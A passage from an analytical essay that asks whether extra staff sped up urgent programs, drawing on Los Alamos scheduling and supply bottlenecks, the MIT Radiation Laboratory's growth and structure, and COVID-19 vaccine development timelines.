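Some of the most useful late recruits seem to have taken over part of this load. Samuel Allison, a former director of the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, arrived in November 1944 and chaired both the December scheduling committee and the Cowpuncher Committee. Hartley Rowe, the chief engineer of the United Fruit Company, came the same month to move the work from rough models to production. Hawkins and colleagues credit him with helping to find machinists and to get a badly delayed component from its supplier. Both men could start without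 learning much nuclear physics from busy colleagues, since Allison already knew it and Rowe's job did not require it.

Secrecy made coordination harder, and would have done so in a laboratory half the size. In the summer of 1943, estimates of when fissile material would arrive were so vague and contradictory that the Governing Board declared scheduling impossible. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants until November.

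### Beds, lathes and buyers

Isolation was perhaps the first requirement for the site, according to *Manhattan District History, Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* (Truslow, 1973). The Army chose a ranch school on a mesa about 35 miles by road from Santa Fe, partly because the school's buildings could house the first arrivals. The shorter road there crossed a one-lane bridge built for ten-ton loads, and heavy rain closed it. The site would have been adequate for a laboratory of a hundred scientists but was awkward for two thousand people.

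Housing ran out in the summer of 1943 and again a year later. On July 17, 1944, the day the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun and so committed itself to a large expansion, it began using a lodge fourteen miles away because it had too few beds. Construction workers also needed beds and strained the supply of power and water. In December builders finished another section of houses, and the laboratory tentatively decided not to add more apartments for families. It had some reason to stop, since the war might end before new ones got much use. From then on it reserved housing for the kinds of employees it could not otherwise hire.

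Machinists were especially scarce. The laboratory had planned its two main shops for about 30 and 40 men. It enlarged one of them in May and July 1944, but recruiting went so slowly that for a time it had too few machinists to fill the space. The new personnel director surveyed the shops and reported in August that uneven pay had damaged morale. After one recruiting attempt failed, six teams set out in early November to find machinists around the country.

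Recruiters brought in 219 men in November and December. By some time in January a third had left, as Hawkins and colleagues report in paragraph 9.47, so the drive produced a lasting gain of about 146 at best. Well over half of those who resigned or were dismissed had blamed living conditions. The Army had housed the recruits without their families, in dormitories worse than the others, and paid them an extra $100 a month in compensation. They worked alongside enlisted machinists who earned much less, which caused some friction. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the men exaggerated some of their complaints but concede that those who stayed had reason to feel badly treated. Recruiters chose men more carefully in a second drive in February 1945, by which time conditions had improved, and fewer of these men left.

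At the end of June the two shops employed 446 men on two shifts. According to paragraph 9.42, the number of machinists was approaching the limit set by the shops' capacity. Within a year, the shortage had therefore shifted from men to space and machines. Employment also peaked ten months after the August survey and only about two weeks before the test, so some of the added capacity came too late to affect the test date much.

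More scientists would have sent more work to the same shops. The shop that served the weapon programs made most items singly or in small lots, and each needed a detailed drawing. Scientists complained about delays in the drafting room, and urgent jobs were late even under a rigid system of priorities. One piece of evidence points the other way. On January 18, 1945, a fire destroyed part of this shop's roof, and its output fell sharply. People at the time thought the laboratory had lost a week at most, partly because the other shop took over some of the work. If that estimate was right, the program could do without a good deal of shop time for a few weeks, at least in January.

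The laboratory bought most of its supplies through offices in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago, whose staff were not allowed to know what the goods were for. Suppliers' questions for scientists had to go through one of these offices, usually by way of Los Angeles, and then through another office at Los Alamos, and the answers came back the same way. The offices bought about 6,000 items in an average month and more than 10,000 in May 1945. Yet they had added no buyers since January 1944, according to paragraph 9.27. The University of California, which ran the offices, said the reason was limits on what it could pay.

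By then so many requests were urgent that the laboratory had to split its highest priority rating into three. Oppenheimer called a meeting in May, and the offices got more staff and permission to communicate directly with Los Alamos. They could probably have had both a year earlier for very little money. Adding a few experienced buyers in the fall of 1944 might well have saved the scientists more time than adding the same number of scientists.

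Purchasing staff could give only limited help because the scientists were used to peacetime suppliers. One group designed a special camera for the first bomb test and began building it before finding out that nobody was making the plate backs it required. Buyers searched the country and found about a third of the number needed. The government then ordered the former manufacturer to stop its other work and make the rest. The cameras were ready in time, but the group might have avoided the problem by checking first whether the parts were available.

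The laboratory's health group also fell behind. From the fall of 1944 it was short of staff and could not keep in touch with everyone who worked with radiation. Its records of their exposure became less accurate as the laboratory grew.

### Borrowing a laboratory in California

A laboratory short of housing and shop equipment can use people who already have them elsewhere. In the fall of 1944, when Los Alamos was running short of both people and facilities, Oppenheimer learned that a rocket project at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had nearly finished its research. Its scientists had experience designing weapons in wartime, and they had their own laboratories, test ranges and purchasing staff. Oppenheimer approached the head of the rocket group, Charles Lauritsen, in November, which led to the Camel project.

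Camel's staff worked on the mechanical and explosive parts of the implosion bomb and on delivering it by air, but did no nuclear physics. Los Alamos also made wide use of Camel's purchasing offices. Camel built practice bombs and ran its own test drops alongside those that Los Alamos ran in Utah. When Los Alamos settled on a single design in the spring of 1945, Camel carried on a standby program in case that design failed. The bomb program could therefore continue work on some alternatives in California when it was too pressed to do so at Los Alamos.

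This arrangement added researchers and their complementary inputs together, which hiring the same people to work in New Mexico would not have done. Coordination still took time. In March and April 1945, several months after the project began, the two laboratories agreed that they did not understand each other's responsibilities and were not exchanging enough information. They set up a liaison office, a teletype link and, eventually, regular flights. Lauritsen was already spending part of his time at Los Alamos and sat on the Cowpuncher Committee.

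### What held up the 1945 schedule

At the end of February 1945, Groves and the laboratory's leaders settled the main outline of the program and set dates for the remaining steps. The table compares some of the dates that Hawkins and colleagues give with what happened. The planned date for the uranium bomb is the one Groves gave in August 1944, according to the Department of Energy.

| Step | Planned date | Actual date |
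|---|---|---|
| Molds for full-size explosive castings | April 2 | May |
| Tests of full-size plutonium parts | May 15 to June 15 | By June 12 |
| First bomb test | July 20 | July 16 |
| Uranium bomb ready for use | August 1 | August 2 |
| Plutonium bomb used | August 20, later August 11 | August 9 |

Another plan set the test for July 4, which would make the actual test twelve days late instead of four days early. In the February schedule, July 4 was only the deadline for starting to assemble the test bomb.

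Paragraph 10.11 attributes the schedule slips mainly to the difficulty of getting good molds. The outside firms that first got the job could not do it. Machinists at Los Alamos suggested design changes, worked out how to make the molds, and sent people to teach the firms. Toolmakers and production engineers who started on the molds in the winter might have saved several weeks, but more physicists without machining skills would not have.

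The laboratory absorbed much of the delay in getting molds by cutting the time for final engineering tests. If the molds had come on time, it might have kept the same date for testing the bomb and used the extra weeks for those engineering tests, with a better chance that the bomb would work.

Plutonium set a firmer limit on how much earlier the bomb test could have come. Los Alamos had tested its full-size plutonium parts by June 12, which was 34 days before the bomb test, so the test could have come about five weeks earlier if everything else had been ready. Hawkins and colleagues describe the plutonium step as more than two weeks late, although it fell within the period their schedule allows. Counting those two weeks, the test could have come about seven weeks earlier. Large shipments of plutonium had begun to arrive in April, at least eleven weeks before the test, but the laboratory still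 had to turn them into parts.

Extra staff elsewhere in the laboratory could have brought the test forward by at most those five to seven weeks. More people could have sped up some of the work in that period, such as placing instruments across several square miles of desert at the test site, and growing numbers of people did go there from Los Alamos as the date approached. Other tasks had to be done in sequence. The plutonium arrived at the site on July 11, and assembly of the explosives began two days later.

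Extra scientists could have done even less to speed up the bombs used against Japan. The first was ready 17 days after the test, and according to paragraph 19.23, accumulating enough fissile material took nearly all of that time. The last of the bomb's uranium reached the Pacific base on July 28 and 29, and the bomb was ready within four days of the final delivery. Bad weather then delayed its use until August 6. More scientists at Los Alamos could have saved four days at most, unless they could have changed how much uranium the bomb needed.

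Groves's August 1944 forecast for the uranium bomb was off by one day. The gun for the bomb was relatively simple, one group did most of the work on it, and the laboratory was confident enough in it to use the bomb without a full test. The date therefore depended on the output of the uranium plants, which was easier to forecast a year ahead than the end of a difficult research project.

It is less clear what determined the date of the plutonium bomb. The July test had used up a bomb's worth of plutonium, so the next bomb had to wait for more. But the supplier of an electrical component was also badly late, and the laboratory could not run the first live tests of that component until August 4 and August 8. The bomb was dropped on August 9. If the plutonium had arrived two weeks sooner, the late component might have delayed the bomb instead. Staff still made a small difference at the end. When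 the forecast showed good weather on August 9 and five bad days after it, the assembly team brought the date forward by two days, accepting that this made the result less certain.

### The case that late additions helped implosion

The dates above limit what an even larger staff could have gained, but the laboratory might have missed those dates without the people it added after August 1944. Hawkins and colleagues come closest to claiming this in paragraphs 15.50 and 15.51, on the electronics group. The laboratory greatly expanded this group in early September 1944, and the group averaged about fifty members over the next year. They built more than a thousand major pieces of equipment for other people's experiments. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that without them many experiments would have taken longer and the bomb would have been late. This judgment comes from a colleague of the group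 and has no measurement behind it, but it is plausible because building amplifiers takes little knowledge of the bomb.

The explosives work offers an even better argument for adding people, and for adding them sooner. Military methods of casting explosives were too crude for implosion, and little scientific work existed to improve them. The casting plant set up a research section in June 1944 with four men, and enlarged it whenever qualified people became available. At first the section had to make castings for other groups' experiments, which left little time for the longer-range problem of making large castings reliably. That problem later held up the schedule. Because the work could be divided and was short of qualified people, ten more of them in early 1944 might have saved weeks.

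The possible gain from adding people earlier is larger but harder to estimate. According to the Department of Energy, Seth Neddermeyer carried out the early implosion tests in relative obscurity while the method had a low priority. It got serious support only after von Neumann visited late in 1943 and suggested improvements. If a stronger group had gained several months in 1943, the laboratory would have spent most of them waiting for plutonium, but it would have run much less risk.

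It is difficult to say how much of the progress after August 1944 came from the new people, because the laboratory made other changes in the same months, any of which could have saved time. It moved existing staff onto implosion, created the scheduling committees, brought in Caltech and dropped its alternative designs. The history does not give each group's progress alongside its size, so the effects cannot be separated.

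Extra people would also have worked on other projects. A group at Los Alamos was studying the hydrogen bomb at low priority, and made more progress only when the end of the war freed people from other work. More physicists in 1944 could have advanced that research considerably without speeding up work on the atomic bomb.

Scientists' one way around the shortage of fissile material was to design a bomb that needed less of it. Von Neumann's suggestion excited Oppenheimer partly because it promised to do this. In May 1945 the theoretical division set up a new group to study weapons that would use uranium more efficiently than the gun could. Any such weapon still depended on a working implosion design. Starting the group a year earlier would more likely have led to more bombs in August 1945 than to an earlier first bomb.

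## The Radiation Laboratory: more people, more projects

The Rad Lab developed many products, whereas Los Alamos had a single deadline and, from the summer of 1944, put much of its new staff on one hard problem. The Rad Lab started with three assignments: a radar for night fighters, a radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system. By the time it closed, it had created over 100 radar systems, according to *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991*, an archive listing from the American Institute of Physics. With so many projects, it was probably the wartime program best able to keep adding people without crowding them.

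### People, money and floor space

| Date | People | Floor space (square feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1940 | 20 to 30 | 10,000 |
| Early 1942 | About 500 | 111,000 |
| End of 1942 | Over 1,000 | No figure |
| August 1945 | 3,897 | Over 400,000, including offices |

The figure for early 1942 comes from an estimate by Lee DuBridge, the physicist who directed the laboratory. After Pearl Harbor he reckoned that it needed 3,000 people, six times its size at the time. Four dates are too few for an annual series, but they show growth slowing, from a doubling of staff every three or four months at first to one about every 16 months after 1942.

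The laboratory's total headcount greatly overstates how many researchers it added. AIP describes growth from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people, which compares physicists with staff of all kinds. Only 1,189 of the staff in August 1945 were scientists and engineers. The rest included technicians, draftsmen, mechanics and secretaries. The number of scientists and engineers therefore grew about 40-fold, compared with about 130-fold for total staff.

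The laboratory's first contract, in October 1940, was for $455,000. At the peak in 1945 it was spending close to $4 million a month, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. That is more than $1,000 per employee per month, so much of it probably went to equipment. Gross and Sampat put OSRD's spending on radar through April 1943 at $28 million. The radar program eventually cost $156.9 million, about two-thirds of it for the Rad Lab. If both totals cover the same contracts, more than four-fifths of the money was spent after April 1943.

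As the staff grew, floor space per person fell from about 220 square feet in early 1942 to about 100 in August 1945, even though the later figure includes offices. In early 1942 the staff worked in five separate places, including an old milk company building, which made coordination harder. But MIT could relieve the space shortage fairly quickly by putting up timber buildings, and the laboratory did not have to wait for any input the way Los Alamos had to wait for plutonium.

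### How new people could stay out of old projects

Every radar of this kind needs a tube to generate the radio waves, a modulator to feed the tube in short pulses, an antenna, a receiver and a display. At their first group meeting in November 1940, the staff divided the research among seven sections, most of which worked on one of these components. An eighth section put the parts together. A better receiver could then improve many radars at once, and a team with an idea for a new radar did not have to invent a receiver first.

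The finished sets all worked on the same principles but differed greatly. *Radar*, an official report on the wartime work by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, mentions hundred-pound units for fast airplanes and sprawling installations run by a whole company of soldiers.

Suppose that developing the shared components takes 60 person-years and turning them into a particular radar takes another 15. The first radar then takes 75 person-years, while ten take 210, or 21 each. Fifteen newcomers can add another radar every year without joining any existing team. Output rises with headcount, as it did in Gustafson's simulations when larger computers ran larger problems, but no individual radar is finished sooner.

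Coordination work also grows more slowly in this arrangement. In a team where everyone deals with everyone else, the fiftieth member adds 49 links. With seven component groups, a new radar project adds seven links, however many projects already exist. But each component group then has one more project to supply, so those groups have to grow too, or the radar projects will have to wait for them.

The laboratory reused its work in this way. Luis Alvarez, one of its physicists, watched a gun-aiming radar track an aircraft in 1941 and realized that a similar set could guide pilots down in bad weather. The first tests failed because the beam sometimes picked up the plane's reflection off the ground, and the working system used three other radars. An antenna that the laboratory developed for long-range warning later went into a bombing radar called Eagle. In March 1941 a team testing the night-fighter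 radar found that it could also detect surfaced submarines. That summer a British liaison scientist arrived with instructions to turn the laboratory toward submarines. DuBridge began to wind down the night-fighter project, originally the top priority, but its staff could build on the work they had already done.

By that fall the laboratory had at least five anti-submarine projects, each for a different type of aircraft. This is one reason to distrust the count of 100 systems, which may treat similar systems as separate achievements. The count also gives a minor variant the same weight as Loran, a navigation system that covered about 30 percent of the Earth's surface by the end of the war.

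OSRD could move a line of work out of the Rad Lab when it had little in common with the rest. A group working on jamming enemy radar started there but soon moved to Harvard, where it became a laboratory of roughly 800 people with its own contract. Gross and Sampat attribute the move to the group's different objectives, staff, culture and security requirements.

Other projects were harder to separate. The largest, Project Cadillac, put a radar in an aircraft to detect targets past the horizon and relayed the picture to a ship. Nine of the laboratory's eleven divisions contributed, and in the summer of 1945 it took about a fifth of all technical staff time, leaving less for other projects. Eagle reached combat late, partly because of competing priorities.

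### Building divisions around leaders

The growth after Pearl Harbor forced the laboratory to reorganize. Edward Bowen, a British radar scientist, proposed splitting it into three independent units, for ground, ship and airborne radar, each developing its own components. The units would not have needed to consult one another, but all three might have designed the same receiver. The component researchers wanted to keep their work together while staying in touch with the people who used it. In March 1942 DuBridge chose a mixture, with some divisions for components and others for complete systems. The two kinds of division had to cooperate constantly, which caused friction but also taught each about the other's problems.

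DuBridge later said that the laboratory never kept to a rigid chart and that "the organization was built around the men available," according to Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022). Surf Wiki's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that DuBridge and his Steering Committee first identified the top scientists and then created divisions for them to lead, ten to begin with and later twelve.

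The laboratory created a new division only when it had somebody able to run it, so the supply of leaders limited the number of divisions. A hundred new engineers could enlarge the existing divisions but could not start another without a leader. The policy also kept the laboratory from creating divisions that nobody was fit to lead, which might have happened if DuBridge had drawn the organization chart first. Los Alamos had a similar shortage of leaders, and its best people ended up on several committees at once. The Rad Lab's Steering Committee, which grew to about twenty people, met weekly to set priorities but left the details to the teams. It could do this because a delay in one radar usually did not hold up the others.

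DuBridge also wanted to keep non-scientists from controlling scientists. He thought such control had increased in the last year or two, but too late to hurt any important part of the program. He was judging his own laboratory, so his opinion is weak evidence that his methods worked.

### Did larger staffs finish sooner?

If new people mostly started new projects, the time each project took should have stayed about the same as the laboratory grew. If extra staff also sped up individual projects, later ones should have been faster. The table gives some of the projects' dates, along with those of a Navy project from before the war.

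| Project | Start | Finish | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy's first shipboard pulse radar | Researcher takes up the problem, January 1934 | Set goes aboard a battleship, December 1938 | 59 |
| Loran | Group forms, January 1941 | First stations enter regular service, October 1942 | 21 |
| Microwave Early Warning | Alvarez has the idea, early 1942 | First set reaches England, January 1944 | 20 to 25 |
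| Cadillac | Navy makes formal request, February 1944 | First production system arrives, March 1945 | 13 |
| Cadillac II | Navy requests a second version, June 1945 | Laboratory has delivered 17 systems, October 1945 | 4 |

The times taken by earlier and later projects are not fairly comparable, although the later ones look faster. The Navy relied on what the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy calls a relative handful of scientists, who had to work out how to generate the pulses and how to send and receive through one antenna. The Rad Lab started with that knowledge and with the cavity magnetron, a powerful British source of microwaves. Cadillac's thirteen months leave out an earlier, modest effort that followed a committee's recommendation in June 1942. Counting from then, Cadillac took 33 months. Cadillac II was probably quick largely because Cadillac already existed.

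Team sizes are available for only two of the laboratory's projects. Loran's group had 73 people. At its peak, Cadillac used a fifth of the technical staff's time, equivalent to about 240 people if "technical staff" means scientists and engineers, plus 160 Navy personnel. Cadillac had a much larger team and finished in fewer months, at least when counted from the formal request. But the two systems had almost nothing in common, and by 1944 the laboratory had better components and its suppliers had more experience. These records are not enough to determine whether larger staffs shortened individual projects. That would require start dates, delivery dates and team sizes for several dozen similar radars.

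The laboratory's fastest result came when it was smallest. About thirty people had a radar working on an MIT roof on January 4, 1941, less than eight weeks after the first group meeting. It used separate antennas for sending and receiving, which would not fit in an aircraft. Six days later, a team led by Jim Lawson, one of the few members with a strong background in amateur radio, had a working switch that let a single antenna do both. Surf Wiki quotes Alvarez as saying that if pay had matched contributions to that first radar, Lawson would have earned over half the payroll. Alvarez was being generous to a colleague, but if he was even roughly right, another thirty physicists that winter would have added much less than the first thirty, unless one of them could contribute as much as Lawson did.

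Many of the best-known systems also started while the laboratory was small. Work on Loran, automatic gun aiming, guided landings and Microwave Early Warning had all begun by about the spring of 1942, when the staff was probably well under a thousand. Cadillac, the biggest project of the later years, came too late to affect the war. So the laboratory may have taken up the most valuable ideas first, in which case later projects were more numerous but worth less on average. The timing of the war exaggerates this pattern, because an equally good idea in 1944 had less time to be useful before the war ended.

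### What the later staff were for

By early 1942 DuBridge wanted most of the additional people for jobs other than research. His estimate of 3,000 covered engineering design, small-batch production, installation, training, field maintenance and analysis of how the military used the equipment. Some industry representatives on the committee that oversaw the laboratory objected that it was moving into industry's territory and was the wrong kind of organization for engineering. The committee still recommended increasing the number of scientists and engineers several-fold. According to Gross and Sampat, the core technology was well advanced by 1943, and much of the work then shifted to engineering, production and deployment.

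Researchers had expected to hand a rough working model to a manufacturer and move on, but few companies had experience with microwave equipment, and a copy of a prototype might not perform like the original. Companies sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about each device and prepare drawings. The laboratory's staff helped hundreds of manufacturers and suppliers, including one that normally made automobile locks. This work was like training new staff on a large scale, though most of the newcomers worked for other organizations.

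Added effort most clearly saved time in small-batch production. In the summer of 1943 the Army ordered 100 Microwave Early Warning sets from General Electric, which did not expect to deliver any before early 1945. The laboratory agreed to build five by hand. The first reached the south coast of England in January 1944, about a year before a factory-made set could have arrived, and was directing fighter patrols on D-Day. Factory production set the schedule, and people who could build a radar by hand were able to bypass it. The gain was limited to five sets, though, the only ones available for use during the war.

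This kind of production, most of it through a separate company set up for the purpose, supplied more than $30 million worth of equipment between 1943 and 1945. That was about 22 percent of the money OSRD allocated to its radar division. For field support, the laboratory's branch in England had about 100 people, less than 3 percent of the peak staff, and most of them were at air bases. Without a count of the staff who went to bases and battlefronts elsewhere, or who supported them from Cambridge, the share of late growth that went into the field is unknown.

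Field staff could keep a good radar from going to waste, since Gross and Sampat report that military testers working without experts often misused new devices or drew the wrong conclusions. But field staff could not overcome every obstacle. One of the five hand-built warning sets went to the Pacific island of Saipan, where it sat in crates for months. More radar designers would not have shortened this delay, because the cause was that local commanders saw little need for the set. Japanese raids then destroyed eleven B-29 bombers. The set was not fully working until January 3, 1945, a month after an admiral gave it the highest priority.

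### A national shortage of physicists

Gross and Sampat report that by October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. The laboratories grew mostly after that date. They could hire younger physicists, retrain people from other fields or take staff from one another, but few eminent physicists were left to recruit.

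The Rad Lab did all three to some extent. It hired from physiology, astronomy, architecture and music, and trained women for technical jobs as the draft took men. Younger physicists were often better suited to the work because many older ones had never learned microwave techniques.

OSRD tried to limit the disruption from the start. In the summer of 1940, its predecessor surveyed universities' staff, facilities and current research, and administrators consulted the list so often that they called it "the Bible." Administrators preferred contractors who needed the fewest new people and the least equipment. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, add that OSRD placed much of its research at universities to avoid relocating their staff. The Rad Lab was a large exception, bringing people from 69 academic institutions to one place. Its founders thought a central laboratory was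 worth the disruption, presumably because so many radars would share the same parts.

Contracts caused little delay. OSRD could review a proposal within a week, and contractors usually began work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. The Rad Lab opened several months before its contract was final. Getting talent from companies was harder, because OSRD was asking them to take their best people off their own problems. Several refused to sign contracts that let the government decide who would own any patents. OSRD's predecessor had to give contractors the first right to patent their inventions, which suggests that some industrial engineers were unavailable because the terms were not good enough.

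OSRD ranked projects when they competed for people. Radar, atomic fission and penicillin were near the top of its list for elite scientists and scarce materials, so they grew partly by getting people and materials that lower-ranked projects could have used.

The radar and bomb programs competed for some of the same people, since the Rad Lab had recruited heavily among physicists who built particle accelerators. Robert Bacher, who led the division for receiver components in 1942, was running the new weapon physics division at Los Alamos two years later. Edwin McMillan, whose team was flying the radar that spotted the submarines, moved more often. *Edwin McMillan*, an oral history interview (Weiner, 1972), covers his war work at MIT, then at an underwater sound laboratory in San Diego, and then at Los Alamos. Adding up the people who served in each program would therefore count McMillan three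 times.

Whether such moves helped the war effort depends on what the physicist would have achieved by staying. By 1943, when Los Alamos was starting up, radar research was far enough along that one more physicist probably mattered less to it than to the bomb. That argument is weaker for leaders like Bacher, because the Rad Lab built its divisions around them. The lab kept growing after he left, but nobody can tell from its size whether work on receivers slowed down.

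A dispute over the draft gives a rough idea of how much losing people would have hurt the laboratory. In spring 1944 the director of the draft in Massachusetts demanded fifty of its men. MIT's president, Karl Compton, protested to the War Department that morale was at an all-time low, and OSRD helped the laboratory keep the men. Losing them would reportedly have disrupted a substantial part of the laboratory's work, although they were a small fraction of the staff. Compton had a strong motive to exaggerate. Still, losing fifty trained people mid-project is likely to hurt more than gaining fifty untrained people would help.

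### Scientists the military did not use

The government was partly responsible for the shortage. *Scientists in Uniform, World War II* (Delo, 1948) reports an Army survey of members of scientific and engineering societies, 15,157 of whom had served in the armed forces during the war. Their replies suggest that the military made good or excellent technical use of 45 percent of them, poor use of about 14 percent, and no technical use of 23 percent.

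Among scientists who had been drafted, 48 percent said the military used their training poorly or not at all, compared with 23 percent of those commissioned directly from civilian life. Some of that gap probably reflects whom the military chose to commission. A comparison among 5,283 civil and mechanical engineers is more informative because they rated how well their technical skills were used both as civilians and in uniform. About 75 percent rated the civilian use excellent, but only 34 percent gave the military use that rating.

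About half of the questionnaires came back, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to return them. Respondents were also rating how well others had used their talents, and people tend to overrate their own talents. But such a bias would affect the ratings of both civilian and military jobs, so it does not easily explain the engineers' answers.

Delo thought that fewer than 50,000 scientists (including engineers) had served in uniform. If the survey was representative, the military made little or no use of the training of up to 18,000 of them, about fifteen times the number of scientists and engineers at the Rad Lab at its peak. Relatively few would have been physicists, who reported better use of their training than chemists or mathematicians did. But the Rad Lab and Los Alamos also needed engineers, chemists and technicians. The radar program lost a physicist whenever one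 moved to the bomb project, whereas Los Alamos could take a chemist from an Army job that required no chemistry with very little loss to anyone. Los Alamos recruited some people this way through the Special Engineer Detachment.

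## COVID-19 vaccines: where extra people helped

The developers of the first COVID-19 vaccines started with most of the technology they needed, whereas the Rad Lab and Los Alamos had to work out much of theirs after they opened. The vaccine developers also announced nearly every step as it happened, so it is easier to see how long each one took.

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on January 11, 2020. The table follows three vaccines from then to their first authorization.

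| Step in 2020 | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech | Oxford and AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design settled | January 13 | Late July, from four candidates | January |
| First batch ready | February 7 | By April 23 | By April 23 |
| First dose in a trial | March 16 | April 23 | April 23 |
| Deal with a large manufacturer | May 1, Lonza | March 17, Pfizer | April 30, AstraZeneca |
| Large trial begins | July 27 | July 27 | May 28 |
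| First result on effectiveness | November 16 | November 9 | November 23 |
| First authorization | December 18, US | December 2, UK | December 30, UK |
| Days from sequence to authorization | 342 | 326 | 354 |

### Two days of design

Clinical Trials Arena reports that Moderna's researchers and their partners at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled the vaccine's design two days after the virus's genetic sequence came out. A thousand more vaccine designers at Moderna in January 2020 could therefore have saved two days at most, less than 1 percent of the time to authorization.

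Designing the mRNA vaccines was quick because other researchers had already done the slow part. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a viral protein, so adapting it to a new virus mostly means changing the instructions. For COVID-19, that protein was the spike, which the virus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works better if its spike keeps the earlier shape. A few years before the pandemic, researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had found that two small changes hold the spike in that shape. Moderna and the Pfizer-BioNTech partnership both used those changes.

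Moderna had also tested its technology in people. By the end of 2019, it had published early trial data for vaccines against two strains of influenza and had good interim results for one against cytomegalovirus, according to *Moderna Timeline*, a chronology by its founding investor, Flagship Pioneering. Oxford's vaccine used a harmless virus to carry the spike gene, a method its researchers had already tested in a MERS vaccine. More scientists could have made a real difference to the design, but only if they had joined this work years before anyone knew it would be urgent.

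The next steps took longer. Moderna needed 25 days to make the first batch and another 17 to test it and ship it to NIH. The first volunteer got a dose 21 days after that, according to dates in a Moderna press release. Some of this time would have been hard to shorten, however many people were added. A standard sterility test, for example, incubates samples for two weeks to see whether anything grows.

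Staff counts for each stage are scarce. Moderna had about 830 employees across all its products at the start of 2020, so the design team must have been a small fraction of that. Gross and Sampat quote Paul Mango, a health department official, as saying that Operation Warp Speed did not need to "place scores of scientists" inside the government. Staff numbers grew later, in the trials and the factories.

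### Where more staff saved time

Moderna's first trial reported on 45 volunteers. For its large trial, roughly 100 sites recruited about 30,000 volunteers in 87 days, or between three and four per site per day. Each site needed people to explain the trial, give injections, draw blood and keep records. This work divides very well because one site does not have to wait for another.

But doubling the number of sites would not have halved the time to a result. The trial counted only infections that began at least two weeks after the second dose, which meant at least six weeks after a volunteer joined. It therefore could not have produced a result in its first six weeks with any number of sites, and it then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus. If infections had come at a steady rate, half as many sites would have delayed the first result by about a month, and twice as many would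 have brought it forward by about three weeks. Infections rose sharply that fall, so both figures are probably too high.

Much of the staff for COVID-19 trials came from other research. For the US health department, Stern and Trusheim (2024, *Transformation of the Clinical Trial Enterprise*) interviewed experts who described staff and some reviewers moving from existing trials to COVID-19 ones. These moves, shutdowns and a lack of volunteers together cut the number of new trials of all kinds by about 10 percent in 2020. As with the wartime physicists, losses in other research offset some of the gain from moving people to the urgent program. One NIH expert also recalled that the agency had to send exhausted employees home to rest.

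The development of the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine is weak evidence that a large, experienced trial staff can save time between stages. Pfizer had about 88,000 employees and a long record of running trials. The two large trials began on the same day, which was 95 days after Pfizer and BioNTech gave their first dose and 133 days after Moderna gave its first. Pfizer and BioNTech were faster even though BioNTech had started with four candidates, which gave them more to compare. Pfizer's staff may explain the difference, but Pfizer and BioNTech could also learn from what Moderna had published, and regulators were telling both teams what they expected.

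Extra people had the most to do in manufacturing. Moderna's president, Hoge (2021), recalled in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* that by July 2020, before the company had proof that its vaccine worked, it had signed up Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, to make the vaccine and Catalent to put it into vials at a plant in Indiana. These firms supplied both trained staff and working plants, as Caltech's rocket group did for Los Alamos.

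Moderna made the deal with Lonza six and a half months before it knew whether its vaccine worked. Engineers therefore equipped the plants while the vaccine was being tested instead of afterward. This saved a great deal of time, but their work would have been worthless if the vaccine had failed. Warp Speed made that risk acceptable for most of its companies by paying for plants and doses in advance.

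Even so, companies had released only about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, according to the GAO, well short of the program's goal of 300 million by that month. Regulators had already authorized two vaccines, so more vaccine researchers at those companies could not have met the goal. More technicians and quality inspectors, whom Warp Speed's officials were trying to find, might have helped if they also had equipment and raw materials.

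### Six vaccines as parallel paths

According to Gross and Sampat, Warp Speed supported eight vaccines and publicly announced six of them. It looked for candidates that could enter trials by the end of 2020 and that factories could make in large quantities soon afterward. The six announced vaccines used three technologies, with two companies working on each.

| Developer | Technology | First US authorization |
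|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | None, though the UK authorized it in December 2020 |
| Novavax | Protein | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | None, though the EU approved a version in November 2022 |

If the government had picked one of the six at random, it would have had a one-in-three chance of getting a vaccine that Americans could use by the end of 2020. It might have done worse choosing by reputation, because Moderna had never brought a product to market, while Sanofi and GSK were two of the largest vaccine makers in the world.

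Backing two companies for each of several technologies guarded against both an unsuitable technology and a company failing with a suitable one. If each technology has a 0.7 chance of being suitable, and a company using a suitable one has a 0.6 chance of success, a single company has a 0.42 chance of success. The chance that at least one of six companies succeeds is 0.70 if they all use the same technology and 0.93 if they are split evenly among three.

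The six vaccines were less independent than this suggests, because they all targeted the spike protein. If the spike had been a poor target, they would probably all have failed. Earlier MERS research had shown that this was unlikely, so it made the portfolio less risky as well as faster to design.

The waste was small compared with the cost of the pandemic. Gross and Sampat cite David Cutler and Lawrence Summers's estimate that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion through 2021. By spring 2021, the agency that paid for most of Warp Speed had signed COVID-19 contracts worth $26.5 billion. Reducing the cost of the pandemic by 0.17 percent would have covered that whole sum. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, Gross and Sampat (2021) argue more generally that in a crisis, spending too much on research costs far less than spending too little. For this reason, some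 economists wanted Warp Speed to back more vaccines.

The time Warp Speed saved is harder to estimate. Pfizer's US contract promised to buy doses but provided no money for development, and Pfizer still won US authorization a week before Moderna, which took a large amount of government development money. That suggests a rich company could manage without such money, at least when its partner had help from the German government. Moderna had no products to sell and could hardly have paid for a 30,000-person trial and several factories by itself in 2020.

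### Large companies that came late

Merck set the previous speed record for developing a vaccine, about four years for mumps. It tried two COVID-19 vaccines and dropped both in January 2021, after early trials showed weaker immune responses than people get from the disease. Merck had about 70,000 employees, more than eighty times as many as Moderna.

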